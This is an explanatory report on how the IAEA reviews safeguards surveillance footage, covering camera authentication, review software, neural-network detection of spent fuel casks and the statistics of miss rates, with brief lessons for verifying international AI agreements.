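# Automated surveillance review in IAEA safeguards and what it suggests for verifying AI agreements

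## What do IAEA inspectors verify, and why do they rely on cameras?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. It also checks that states do not use civil nuclear material and facilities to make weapons, through measures known as safeguards. Inspectors audit nuclear material accounts, measure uranium and plutonium, and leave seals, cameras and radiation detectors in place between visits. They later examine the recorded images for events relevant to safeguards, a task called surveillance review. Software helps them do this. In the year to June 2025, the agency authorised image analysis by neural networks at seven facilities in Canada, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

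### What a state agrees to

The IAEA can apply safeguards only with a state's consent. The IAEA brochure *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* explains that the agency's Statute authorises it to set up and run safeguards, and that each state accepts them by concluding a safeguards agreement. Most states have done so because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires it of every member without nuclear weapons.

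Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the most common kind, a state places all its nuclear material under safeguards. It must keep a national system of accounts for the material, report its initial holdings and any later changes to the IAEA, describe the design of its nuclear facilities, and admit inspectors to check its reports.

Such an agreement works well for declared material, which is material the state has reported. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had hidden nuclear work from the agency, and inspectors who visited only declared sites had little chance of finding it. In response, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol also reports on uranium mining, nuclear research, relevant imports and exports, and its plans for nuclear energy, and gives inspectors access to places where it has declared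 no nuclear material. Cameras contribute little to the search for undeclared work, because the agency can install them only at places it knows about.

The IAEA publishes its safeguards conclusions once a year, and their wording depends on what each state has signed. The latest figures come from the agency's Safeguards Statement for 2025, as summarised by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 138 also had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of these 138 states. It concluded this only for declared material in the other 63, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

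Eleven states received no conclusion because they still have an old protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA explains that this protocol suspends the state's duty to send an initial report and the agency's right to verify. A few states with larger programmes accept only partial coverage. Nuclear Engineering International reports that India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards on particular items, and that the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT accept them at selected facilities.

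### Accounts, measurements and the time between visits

Spent fuel is fuel that a reactor has already used, and it contains plutonium. At a power station that keeps its spent fuel in a pool of water, the inspector first compares the operator's records with the reports that the state sent to the IAEA. If the operator's records list 600 fuel assemblies and the state has reported 598, the inspector knows before looking into the pool that there is a discrepancy to explain.

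Inspectors also count the assemblies and measure some of the material, because a ledger can be consistent and still false. They use portable instruments to read the material's radiation on the spot without altering it, a method called non-destructive assay. For greater precision, they take small samples and send them to a laboratory. In 2023 the IAEA used 1,056 non-destructive assay systems and collected 565 samples of nuclear material. It also took 600 environmental samples, which can carry traces of work that the state never reported.

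Inspectors count and measure to establish what is in the pool on the day of their visit. An operator who wanted to remove fuel would wait until they had left, so the agency uses seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. A seal on a container or a hatch shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over the pool records whether anyone has lifted fuel out. The agency combines the two, often with radiation detectors, because inspectors cannot tell from a broken seal what left the container, or from a picture of a crane moving a heavy cask what the cask holds.

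If the combined record from seals and images has no gap, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge: it knows that the material an inspector measured last time is still there, unchanged. The inspector can then examine the seals and images instead of measuring everything again. If a camera has failed or a seal has come off, the earlier measurement is much less useful and inspectors may have to repeat it, which is slow and difficult for fuel inside a closed storage cask.

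Some operations would also occupy an inspector for weeks. The IAEA's example is the refuelling of a light water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. Cameras and radiation detectors record the whole process, and inspectors check afterwards whether the operator did what it had declared. The equipment also helps when war or disease makes inspections harder. In Ukraine, where fighting has restricted inspectors' access, the agency has used unattended equipment to maintain continuity of knowledge, and it relied on data sent from facilities during the COVID-19 pandemic.

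### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

How often inspectors must return depends first on two figures the IAEA sets for each type of nuclear material. The significant quantity is the approximate amount from which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA should detect the diversion of that amount. For plutonium in spent fuel, the significant quantity is 8 kilograms and the goal is three months. For natural uranium, the figures are 10 tonnes and one year. They differ because natural uranium takes more work to turn into a weapon. Plutonium in spent fuel must be chemically separated from the rest of the fuel, whereas natural uranium must be either enriched or irradiated in a reactor to produce plutonium, which must then be separated.

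If inspectors check a spent fuel pool every January and the operator removes 8 kilograms of plutonium in February, they would discover the loss eleven months later, when the goal is to detect it within three. The agency therefore needs a valid check on the pool every quarter, compared with one a year for a store of natural uranium. The three-month goal still applies when a pool has cameras, but the check can then consist of examining images and seals. Where a facility sends its data to the inspectorate (remote data transmission), part of the check needs no visit.

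Some plants handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, which inspectors can't count item by item. These plants always show small differences between what went in and what came out, and an inspector has to judge whether a difference lies within measurement error. The IAEA draws up a statistical balance of the material for every such plant that holds or processes more than one significant quantity. These include enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, where operators extract plutonium from spent fuel. Both types have historically taken far more inspection effort per site than reactors.

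The agency also adjusts how often it inspects to each country. Its analysts list the routes a country could take to acquire material for a weapon: diverting declared material, misusing a declared facility or building a secret one. They estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). The agency checks more often and more intensively for routes that are short or that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If the agency has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, the country qualifies for a lighter set of inspections, known as integrated safeguards.

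### The size of the task

The table compares 2023 and 2025, the last two years for which this report has broad figures. The 2023 figures are the IAEA's own. The 2025 figures come from Sada El-Balad and from a video the IAEA showed at its safeguards symposium, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2025 |
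|---|---|---|
| States where the IAEA applied safeguards | 189 | 190 |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,367 | more than 1,400 |
| Field verifications | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

Xinhua gives the number of states in 2025 as 191, the same as the number with agreements in force. The exception is probably North Korea, where the agency has no inspectors.

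In 2023 inspectors spent 14,302 calendar days in the field across 1,367 locations. Each location averaged a little more than ten days and between two and three verifications, though a large reprocessing plant requires many times the effort of a university laboratory. On most days, most facilities have no inspector on site, and the agency learns what happens there from instruments and paperwork.

The agency measures effort partly in calendar days but mainly in person-days of inspection (PDIs). A PDI is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for at most eight hours in total. Two inspectors who work at a plant for three days use six PDIs, and an inspector who stays for only an hour uses one. Time at headquarters does not count, so moving work from the plant to an office in Vienna lowers the number of PDIs even if the work takes just as long. A fall in PDIs can therefore overstate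 the labour saved by cameras.

The IAEA has few inspectors. Its brochure lists a core group of just over 275, within a Department of Safeguards that had 848 staff in 2023. If the number of inspectors was about the same that year, they spent an average of about 52 days each in the field. The agency also cannot add inspectors quickly, because new ones take a six-month introductory course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025.

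Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by nearly 25% between 2015 and 2025, and the number of facilities rose by about 10%. The IAEA had 216,448 significant quantities under safeguards in 2019 and 235,939 in 2023. Much of the added material is spent fuel, which accumulates as reactors run. The increase in material somewhat overstates the extra work, because another hundred significant quantities in a pool that inspectors already visit take much less effort to verify than the same amount at a new site.

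Funding has not kept pace. In 1985 the Geneva Group, which brings together the largest contributors to the United Nations, recommended that the IAEA's budget grow only with inflation. Member states have made exceptions, for instance after the Chernobyl accident, but have largely kept to this principle of zero real growth. The regular budget for safeguards was 145 million euros in 2020, when the safeguards department had 875 staff. By 2023 the budget had risen to 162 million euros, an increase of about 12% before adjusting for inflation, and the department had 27 fewer people. Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, describes the setting in World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* (2026) as more financially strained than ever.

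Instruments are an obvious way for a fixed staff to handle a growing task, but they cost money too. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget pays for inspections, while new capabilities increasingly depend on voluntary contributions from states and other partners. In mid-2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other assets on its register, bought for more than 259 million euros. It expects that from the late 2020s replacing them will cost more than contributors have given in the past.

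### Why designers of AI agreements look to safeguards

An AI agreement would be an agreement between states that limits AI development or use, or sets conditions on it. It might cap the computing power (compute) that a developer may use in a single training run, require owners to declare large stocks of specialised chips, or oblige developers to test a system before they release it. No such agreement has a verification system in operation, so any lessons from the nuclear case are inferences. The case is useful because the IAEA has spent decades checking sensitive sites in states that distrust one another, with few inspectors and with monitoring equipment that runs between visits. Large data centres, like nuclear plants, are fixed buildings full of equipment that inspectors can count. The IAEA's Statute lets it apply safeguards to arrangements between states at their request, but those safeguards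 concern nuclear materials, equipment and activities, so the agency could hardly verify an AI agreement under its present mandate. The drafters of an AI agreement would also need to define an amount of compute that matters and a time within which inspectors must notice its misuse, as the IAEA does with its 8 kilograms and three months. If the agreement limited training runs that last a few weeks, inspectors would have far less time to detect a violation than they have with spent fuel, and quarterly visits alone could not enforce the limit.

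## How does an image get from the camera to an inspector's finding?

Between visits, the agency's record of a spent fuel pool consists largely of still pictures. A camera takes a picture, signs and encrypts it, and stores it at the plant or sends it to the agency. Review software checks that the picture is genuine, searches the sequence for movement or particular objects, and flags the pictures that may matter. An inspector examines these, decides what happened and records the finding in a report. Neural networks have recently changed how the software searches. The other steps are older, and the networks would be of little use without them, because an inspector can conclude nothing from a picture that someone could have forged.

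### Taking the picture

IAEA cameras must run unattended for long periods, often in harsh conditions. The agency repeatedly looked for a commercial product that could do this, but even the closest candidates would have needed expensive changes, according to its instrument handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). The agency moved from film to videotape and then to digital cameras, and it now uses a purpose-built model, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), a set of training slides from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes a camera with a 5-megapixel sensor that takes up to one picture a second. It can record four different fields of view at once, so it can sometimes replace several older cameras.

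The camera's view must cover the whole area of interest, and technicians then set the interval between pictures. The agency requires any movement of a safeguarded item to appear in at least two pictures, because a single picture of a cask beside a pool does not show whether it is arriving or leaving. The interval must also be much shorter than the shortest time anyone would need to remove the item.

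Suppose moving a cask out of the pool area takes 40 minutes and the camera takes a picture every ten minutes. If the cask comes into view at 10:03 and leaves at 10:43, it appears in the pictures from 10:10, 10:20, 10:30 and 10:40. A 40-minute movement yields at least four pictures whenever it starts, so inspectors could lose two of them to a fault and still tell which way the cask moved. A 15-minute movement might yield only one picture, and a nine-minute movement could fall between two pictures. At this interval, the two-picture rule holds only for movements that last 20 minutes or more.

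A shorter interval would catch faster movements but produce more pictures. At one picture every ten minutes, a camera takes 144 a day and 52,560 a year. If all of the agency's roughly 1,400 cameras used that interval, they would take about 73.6 million pictures a year. At one picture a second, the total would be 600 times as large. The real number is different because the agency chooses the interval to suit each location.

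Twenty cameras at a single plant, each taking a picture every ten minutes, produce 86,400 pictures in 30 days. An inspector who looked at each for one second would need 24 hours, or three eight-hour working days. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar workload in practice, with inspectors at some facilities spending several person-days on one month of footage.

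An event can also trigger the picture. The NGSS camera accepts signals from electronic seals, so it can take a picture when someone opens one. At a fuel fabrication plant, the agency has used a camera that responds when a detector counts neutrons above a set threshold. Triggers reduce the number of pictures of an empty hall, but if the trigger fails, the camera misses the event. A power cut that puts out the lights can also make the record inconclusive, so the agency developed a battery-powered LED lamp as a backup.

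### Proving that the picture is genuine

An operator who had removed fuel might try to edit the cask out of the recorded pictures. To make such edits detectable, the camera signs each picture before it leaves the camera's housing. The camera condenses the image data into a short number and uses a secret key to turn that number into a signature. The inspectorate can use the matching public key to check that the signature came from this camera and belongs to this picture. If anyone alters even one pixel, the check fails. According to Sandia National Laboratories, authentication of this kind also guards against deletion, insertion or duplication of data.

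The scheme works only while the key stays secret, and the camera hangs for months in a building that the operator controls. The NGSS camera therefore has a tamper-indicating housing that destroys the keys if someone breaks into it. An intruder could still disable the camera, which would leave a gap in the record for inspectors to find, but could not use it to sign forgeries. Because all the sensitive parts are inside this housing, the agency can let other people install or replace the rest.

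The camera signs each picture to protect the inspectorate against forgery, then encrypts it with the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher. The encryption mainly protects the state and the plant operator, who may not want outsiders to see inside a nuclear facility.

The same design allows several parties to use one camera. The inspectorate acts as the certificate authority, certifying which public key belongs to which device. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (Hadfi, 2014) describes procedures for several inspectorates and states to share the data and review it independently. In the European Union, for example, one set of cameras can serve both the IAEA and Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate.

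Cryptography protects an image only after the camera has captured it. If someone held a photograph of an undisturbed pool in front of the camera, the camera would correctly sign and encrypt the false scene. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder for its older cameras to defend against tampering in front of the lens. A range finder measures the distance to whatever the camera is facing, so a photograph held close to the camera should give a shorter reading than the pool would. A second camera at another angle would also make the deception harder.

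### Getting the pictures to a reviewer

An NGSS installation stores each picture on a memory card in the camera, on a card in a separate unit, and on a pair of mirrored drives. The camera and the other units have backup power, so an operator could not immediately stop the recording by cutting the cable or the mains supply.

Inspectors can collect the stored pictures on their next visit. Where the state allows it, the installation can instead send them to headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office, for instance by telephone line or satellite. The connection doesn't have to be secure, because the pictures are already signed and encrypted. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote transmission at light water reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

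The choice affects how soon the agency can notice a removal. If inspectors collect the pictures once a quarter, the evidence can stay on a drive at the plant for almost three months. With remote transmission, the pictures can reach Vienna the same day, but that helps only if a person or program examines them soon after they arrive.

The equipment rarely fails. For the same year, the IAEA reported availability above 99.9% for its digital surveillance, its electronic seals and the measuring systems it uses in the field. It calculates availability as one minus the number of failures per use, so the figure means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. It does not show how long a failed camera was out of action, which determines the length of the gap in the record.

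Replacing the cameras has taken much longer than the agency planned. In 2011 it intended to start in 2012 and finish by 2020. In 2014 Hadfi expected it to replace more than 1,200 cameras within four to five years, and mentioned outdated infrastructure at the facilities as a difficulty. The agency had almost finished by mid-2025. For more than a decade, inspectors had to review pictures from two generations of cameras.

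### Searching for changes

Inspectors reviewed these pictures for more than two decades with the General Advanced Review Software (GARS). The program decrypts the pictures and checks their signatures. It also searches for missing pictures and for black images, which can result from a covered lens or a lighting failure. An inspector can then play the sequence like a video, enhance single images and display pictures from several cameras together.

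To avoid looking at every picture, the inspector can use scene-change detection. The inspector first marks an area of interest in the image, such as the hatch a cask must pass through. GARS compares successive pictures within that area and flags those in which something has changed. In the example of the 40-minute movement, it would flag the 10:10 picture, in which the cask has appeared, and the 10:50 picture, in which it has gone. It would also flag the pictures in between if the cask had moved within the area. If nothing else happened that day, the inspector would have a handful of pictures to examine instead of 144.

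The method is simple and needs no training data, but it detects changes without identifying their cause. A worker walking past the hatch can trigger a flag just as a cask can. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018) points out that much of the footage shows daily operations irrelevant to safeguards, and that GARS had few functions to filter them out. At a busy plant, an inspector could still have to examine a large share of the images.

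The inspector must also know in advance where a relevant event would happen. Versino (2014) explains in *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* that areas of interest suit regular processes, and that the reviewer needs specific knowledge of the process to place them well. An operator who wanted to hide a removal would have a reason to depart from that process. If a cask left by an unusual route outside the marked area, the camera would record it but GARS would not flag it.

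The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed a program called VideoZoom to reduce this dependence. VideoZoom detects changes across the whole image and condenses them into summaries with four levels of detail. The reviewer starts with the coarsest summary, zooms in on changes that look interesting and skips those that clearly do not matter. The deepest level shows the full photographs. A summary might show that something large crossed a part of the hall where nothing usually moves, even though nobody had marked that part beforehand.

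A group of IAEA inspectors tried VideoZoom on a set of test reviews, and Versino reported promising results for finding relevant events, efficiency and ease of use. The agency then asked for further development so that the program could read NGSS pictures. VideoZoom let reviewers look through changes more quickly, but they still had to recognise each one themselves because the program did not identify objects.

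As GARS became difficult to maintain, the IAEA and Euratom developed its successor, the Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR). *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) presents the software as a replacement with room for later additions. NGSR plays pictures from several old and new cameras in sync, so an inspector can follow a cask from one field of view to the next. The inspector can save a half-finished review, resume it later and generate a report from it. NGSR also detects motion better than GARS. Its modular design mattered most later, because it allowed the agency to add machine learning without writing another review program.

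### Recognising a cask

People can train a neural network to distinguish a cask from a worker. The network passes an image through many layers of calculation. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges and surfaces, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The final layer assigns a class, such as "cask", with a score for how strongly the image supports it. To train the network, people label the objects in a large set of images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings until its output matches the labels.

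Cui and colleagues at Brookhaven and Sandia National Laboratories in the US proposed this approach at the IAEA's 2018 safeguards symposium. Inspectors had told them that some of the slowest reviews concerned transfers of spent fuel from a pool to dry storage. The operator places the fuel in a heavy container called a cask, dries the cask and moves it to a storage area. Each cask can take one to two weeks. People, cranes and other containers move through the same scene, and the inspector has to follow the cask across several cameras while under pressure to finish. Six cameras, each taking a picture every ten minutes, would produce 12,096 pictures in two weeks.

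The team wanted software that could run on an inspector's laptop, so it started from a fast detector called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). Many earlier detectors first proposed thousands of regions that might contain an object, then examined each one. YOLO calculates the position and class of all objects in a single pass. The reviewer sees a box around each object in the picture, with its class and score.

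Obtaining training images was harder. A detector usually needs thousands or tens of thousands of marked examples, and the agency could not freely share pictures from inside nuclear plants with outside developers. The team therefore used transfer learning, taking a network that others had trained on everyday objects such as dogs and cars and retraining it on a small set of new images. The parts of the network that respond to edges and basic shapes could stay mostly unchanged, because a cask also has edges and surfaces.

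The team took and labelled about 650 images of drums and other containers instead of using pictures from plants. It tested the detector on footage from a hall at Brookhaven where workers package radioactive waste, and from an experiment at Sandia that used white drums as stand-ins for fuel casks. Staff there moved the drums by crane in and out of a concrete vault that represented a fuel pool. The detector could locate the containers after training on fewer than 300 images. This was good evidence that the method could learn from little data, but weaker evidence that it would work in real plants, where the casks and the surroundings look different.

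Three years later, the IAEA's own staff led the work and used real surveillance pictures. Thomas and colleagues collected 2,384 pictures of spent fuel casks from 23 cameras in five nuclear facilities and marked the casks by hand. They trained the detector on about 1,900 of these and tested it on the other 475. Training on fewer pictures worked nearly as well, which made the method more practical because someone has to mark every cask in every training picture.

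A detector of this kind examines each picture separately, but an inspector wants to know what happened over time. A cask beside the pool at 10:10 may be on its way in or out. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (2021), Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues therefore also trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one picture to the next. In early trials, it could indicate when a cask entered or left a pool, which an inspector can then compare with the operator's declarations.

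Software that searches for casks may not notice fuel in a container of a different shape. It can therefore be less sensitive than GARS, which flags any large enough change in the marked area. The IAEA team had begun to explore a partial remedy, a network that learns from unmarked footage and flags unexpected behaviour. For now, an inspector who uses only object recognition is limited to searching for what its developers thought of.

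### The system for CANDU reactors

The agency built its first working system for CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that uses natural uranium and heavy water. In 2021 the project covered both CANDU and light water reactors. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) focuses on casks moving from CANDU fuel ponds to dry storage, because reviewing these transfers is particularly burdensome for inspectors.

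The system now runs on dedicated servers, although the 2018 proposal envisaged a laptop. The agency's developers chose servers because inspectors who started the networks from within NGSR might have to wait a long time for the results. The plant sends its camera data to the inspectorate, and a server automatically runs the networks on the images. The results go into NGSR, so the relevant events are already flagged when an inspector opens the review.

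NGSR can also create a report template and fill it with safeguards-relevant activities from a predefined set. For the cask in the earlier example, the template might list a departure from the pool that morning. The inspector examines the pictures behind each entry and interprets the event. Thomas and colleagues report that, in tests, the networks found relevant activities far more accurately than motion detection did. They describe NGSR as a tool to support decisions.

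Suppose the operator declared one transfer for that week and the software flagged two. The extra flag might come from an empty cask that workers moved out of the way, an error by the network or an undeclared removal. The inspector would look at the pictures and compare them with the operator's records, the seals and any radiation measurements. In NDTV's *Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It*, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, promised that the agency would never act "without the critical eye of our experts".

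With a prefilled template, the inspector mostly checks entries instead of searching the footage for events. A false entry is fairly easy to find, because the inspector can open the picture and see that there is no cask. But if the network has missed a cask, no entry leads the inspector to the right picture. The inspector could still discover the omission through a discrepancy with the operator's records or another instrument, or by looking through some of the unflagged pictures.

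The arrangement works best where the state permits remote transmission. If inspectors have to carry the pictures back from the plant, a server can't start processing them until the inspectors return. The software would still shorten the review, but the agency wouldn't learn about an event until after the next visit.

### Adapting the software to each plant

Casks differ in size, colour and shape from one facility to another, and so do the halls where cameras film them. A network that works well at a Canadian plant may therefore need retraining for a Japanese one. Someone has to find suitable pictures and mark the objects in them, which offsets some of the time the network later saves.

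*Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira, 2022) describes how researchers at the JRC tried to reduce this work by combining pretrained networks with synthetic data and a few real images. Synthetic images are useful because developers can make them without access to the plant, and the computer that generates them records where it placed each object. The team tested the method only in a laboratory, so the results show its potential but not how well it would perform in a plant.

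The JRC also developed Next Generation Model Training (NGMT), a tool that lets users train their own models. NGMT uses a separate small model for each camera and each area of interest, rather than one detector for all of them. A large pretrained network first converts the selected part of the picture into numbers that describe its content. A much smaller program, called a classifier, then learns to sort these descriptions into two groups, such as "cask present" and "cask absent". The user supplies examples of each group and can add more where the classifier makes mistakes.

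This keeps training quick because the large network stays fixed and only the classifier is trained. The classifier's task is also easier than a general detector's. It only has to separate two kinds of picture from one camera, which always points at the same corner of the same hall, rather than recognise a cask against any background.

However, the classifier again relies on marked areas, which VideoZoom was meant to make less important. Within the marked area, it can tell a cask from a worker, which GARS cannot do, but it will miss a cask that passes outside. If technicians move the camera or the operator rearranges the hall, the user may have to train the model again. An inspectorate with 1,400 cameras would also have to track and test a very large number of models.

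The IAEA plans to use both approaches. In mid-2025 its own deep-learning analysis was already part of NGSR, and the agency intended to add NGMT as a complementary way to detect objects. Judging from the nuclear case, an inspectorate for an AI agreement might face a similar choice if it used cameras in data centres. Data centres also differ in layout, and the inspectorate would start without an archive of marked pictures.

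### From proposal to routine use

Before inspectors can use new equipment or software routinely, the agency tests it for reliability, compliance with its specifications and suitability for their use, and then authorises it. Deep-learning review had reached this stage at the seven Canadian facilities by June 2025, less than seven years after it was proposed at the 2018 symposium. Much of the basic technology, including YOLO and the cameras, already existed at the start. Developers then collected pictures from real plants, built the servers and the link to NGSR, and worked with inspectors to find out which reviews the software should support.

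The agency had also validated the software for one facility in Japan. It distinguishes this from the authorisation in Canada, so the software had presumably passed technical tests for the Japanese facility but was not yet cleared for routine use there. Japan has no CANDU power reactors, which suggests that the agency was extending the method to another type of facility.

By mid-2025, neural networks had reached a small part of the agency's surveillance. Seven facilities are about 0.5% of the more than 1,400 facilities and other locations under safeguards, though this understates the progress because many of those places have no cameras. The agency had cameras at about 170 sites in 2011, and seven is roughly 4% of that. The 4% is only a rough guide, because one site can contain several facilities and the number of cameras has grown.

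Extending the method will depend partly on hardware. The IAEA and the Canadian government are adding safeguards equipment at operating CANDU reactors and their dry storage facilities. In the year to June 2025, they finished installing cameras at one site and settled the specifications for one of three dry storage facilities. They were still discussing installations at other facilities, including the cost and who would pay.

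The agency may now use neural networks at more than seven facilities. At the opening of the safeguards symposium in November 2026, Massimo Aparo listed the continued development of inspectors' equipment among the achievements of the previous four years, but Xinhua's account of the opening contains no newer count.

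## How far can inspectors rely on automated review?

Inspectors have good reason to let software search their footage for ordinary cask movements, but much less reason to assume that everything it leaves unflagged is irrelevant. In published tests, neural networks recognised casks well and greatly reduced the number of events people had to examine. The tests reveal little about how often a network misses an important movement, particularly one an operator is trying to hide.

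### How well networks find casks in single pictures

The best-documented result for the IAEA's own software dates from 2021, when Thomas and colleagues reported a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 test pictures. This metric combines precision, the share of the detector's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of the casks present that it finds, so 92.9% is not the share of casks the detector found. The miss rate is 100% minus recall, so a detector with 95% recall misses 5% of the casks.

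Precision and recall depend on how confident the detector must be before it flags an object. Suppose a set of pictures contains 120 casks. With a strict threshold, the detector flags 100 objects, of which 90 are casks, so its precision is 90% and its recall 75%. With a looser threshold, it flags 150 objects, of which 114 are casks, so recall rises to 95% but precision falls to 76%. Testers plot precision against recall for every threshold, and the area under the curve is the average precision. A perfect detector scores 100%. When there are several kinds of object, testers take the mean of their average precisions, but the 2021 test included only casks.

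In the 2018 trial at Brookhaven, Cui and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 80.66%. An inspector works with one threshold and needs to know the miss rate at that setting, which this score doesn't give. The team also found that the score rose when people had marked the objects' edges more precisely, but how tightly a box fits a cask hardly matters to an inspector.

The test also counted casks in single pictures, whereas inspectors want to catch movements. Suppose a detector misses one cask in ten, and a moving cask appears in four pictures. If the errors were independent, the detector would miss one movement in 10,000. But if it misses a cask because the paint is an unfamiliar colour, it will probably miss it in all four pictures. The miss rate for movements could therefore be far lower than the miss rate for single pictures, or almost the same.

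The way the team chose its test pictures probably made the task easier too. It picked them at random, apparently from the same collection as the training pictures, so both sets probably came from the same 23 cameras. A camera that photographs a stationary cask every ten minutes produces nearly identical pictures, and some of these may have ended up in both sets. In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) warn that a random test set often lacks the complications of real use, and that leaks of test information into development inflate the results. A harder test would be to train the detector on pictures from four of the five facilities and try it on the fifth.

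### What a smaller pile of events proves

In a 2024 paper, Thomas and colleagues report that the networks had a large advantage over motion detection at CANDU plants, but they give no figure for it in the abstract. Much of the gain may be fewer false alarms, because motion detection flags almost anything that moves in the marked area.

Suppose a scene changes 400 times and ten of those changes are cask movements. Motion detection flags all 400 changes, so it catches every cask movement, but only 2.5% of its flags are correct. A network flags 12 changes, nine of which are cask movements, so 75% of its flags are correct. The network is far more accurate by most measures and leaves the inspector much less to examine, but it misses one cask movement that motion detection caught.

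The largest reported reduction in manual review comes from Euratom, which uses the Next Generation Model Trainer (NGMT). According to the Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026), inspectors trained the tool to pick out periods when relevant activities may have occurred. Over six months, it reduced the number of events for manual review from 700 to 11, or by 98%. Seven hundred events in six months is fewer than four a day, so the example probably comes from one installation, or even one camera. Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU.

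The announcement also claims the tool still spots "everything that matters". The 98% reduction doesn't establish this, because a program that kept 11 of the 700 events at random would achieve the same reduction. Someone who knew only that the tool had kept 11 events and discarded 689 also couldn't tell the invented cases below apart.

| Relevant events among the 11 kept | Relevant events among the 689 discarded | Miss rate |
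|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |

To find out which case applies, someone has to examine the discarded events.

### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

A false alarm usually takes up a little of an inspector's time, whereas a miss could let a significant quantity of plutonium leave a pool unnoticed. A miss also affects later inspections, because inspectors who believe the record is unbroken may rely on an old measurement instead of repeating it. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) therefore lists the need to "penalize false-negatives" (misses) as a requirement for surveillance software.

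Developers can make the software miss fewer relevant events by lowering the probability threshold for flagging them. Suppose the inspectorate considers one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the software estimates a probability *p* that an event is relevant. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, ignoring the event has an expected loss of 1,000 × *p*, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Flagging is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The calculation works only if the estimates are realistic, meaning that about one in a thousand events scored at 0.1% is relevant.

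However, a low threshold produces many false alarms, because relevant pictures are so rare. The Joint Research Centre's *VideoZoom* puts them at less than 0.01% of a typical stream. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes would record about five relevant pictures a year among 52,560. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the inspector would have to look through more than 500 false alarms to find those five. An inspector who has just dismissed 200 empty scenes may dismiss a relevant picture too quickly, so too many false alarms can also cause misses.

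The rarity of relevant pictures also makes overall accuracy a poor guide. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the pictures correctly.

### How many test events are enough?

Software can find every event in a test and still miss some later. Suppose testers give it *n* independent relevant events and it finds them all. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

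If automated review misses none of 100 test events, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Testers need about 300 events without a miss to lower that limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

The most favourable reading of the Euratom example is that all 11 events were relevant and inspectors confirmed that the other 689 were not. Even then, the miss rate could be as high as 24%. This figure comes from the exact calculation, because the rule of three is slightly too pessimistic for so few events. At 22 relevant events a year, the site would take more than 13 years to produce 300.

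Euratom could reach 300 sooner by combining results from many sites. But NGMT uses a separate model for each camera and area of interest, so a combined result would measure how well the training procedure works on average, and the model for one badly lit hall could still perform poorly.

The events must also be independent. If an operator moves 30 identical casks along the same route in one month, each transfer tests the software in nearly the same way. Thirty transfers at different plants, with different casks and lighting, would provide much better evidence.

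### Checking what the software discards

Once the software is in use, inspectors can keep testing it by examining a random sample of the events it discards. Suppose five of the 689 discarded events are relevant. If inspectors check a tenth of the 689, or 69, each relevant event has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so inspectors would find at least one about 41% of the time. Including the 11 flagged events, they would examine 80 events, which is still 89% fewer than 700.

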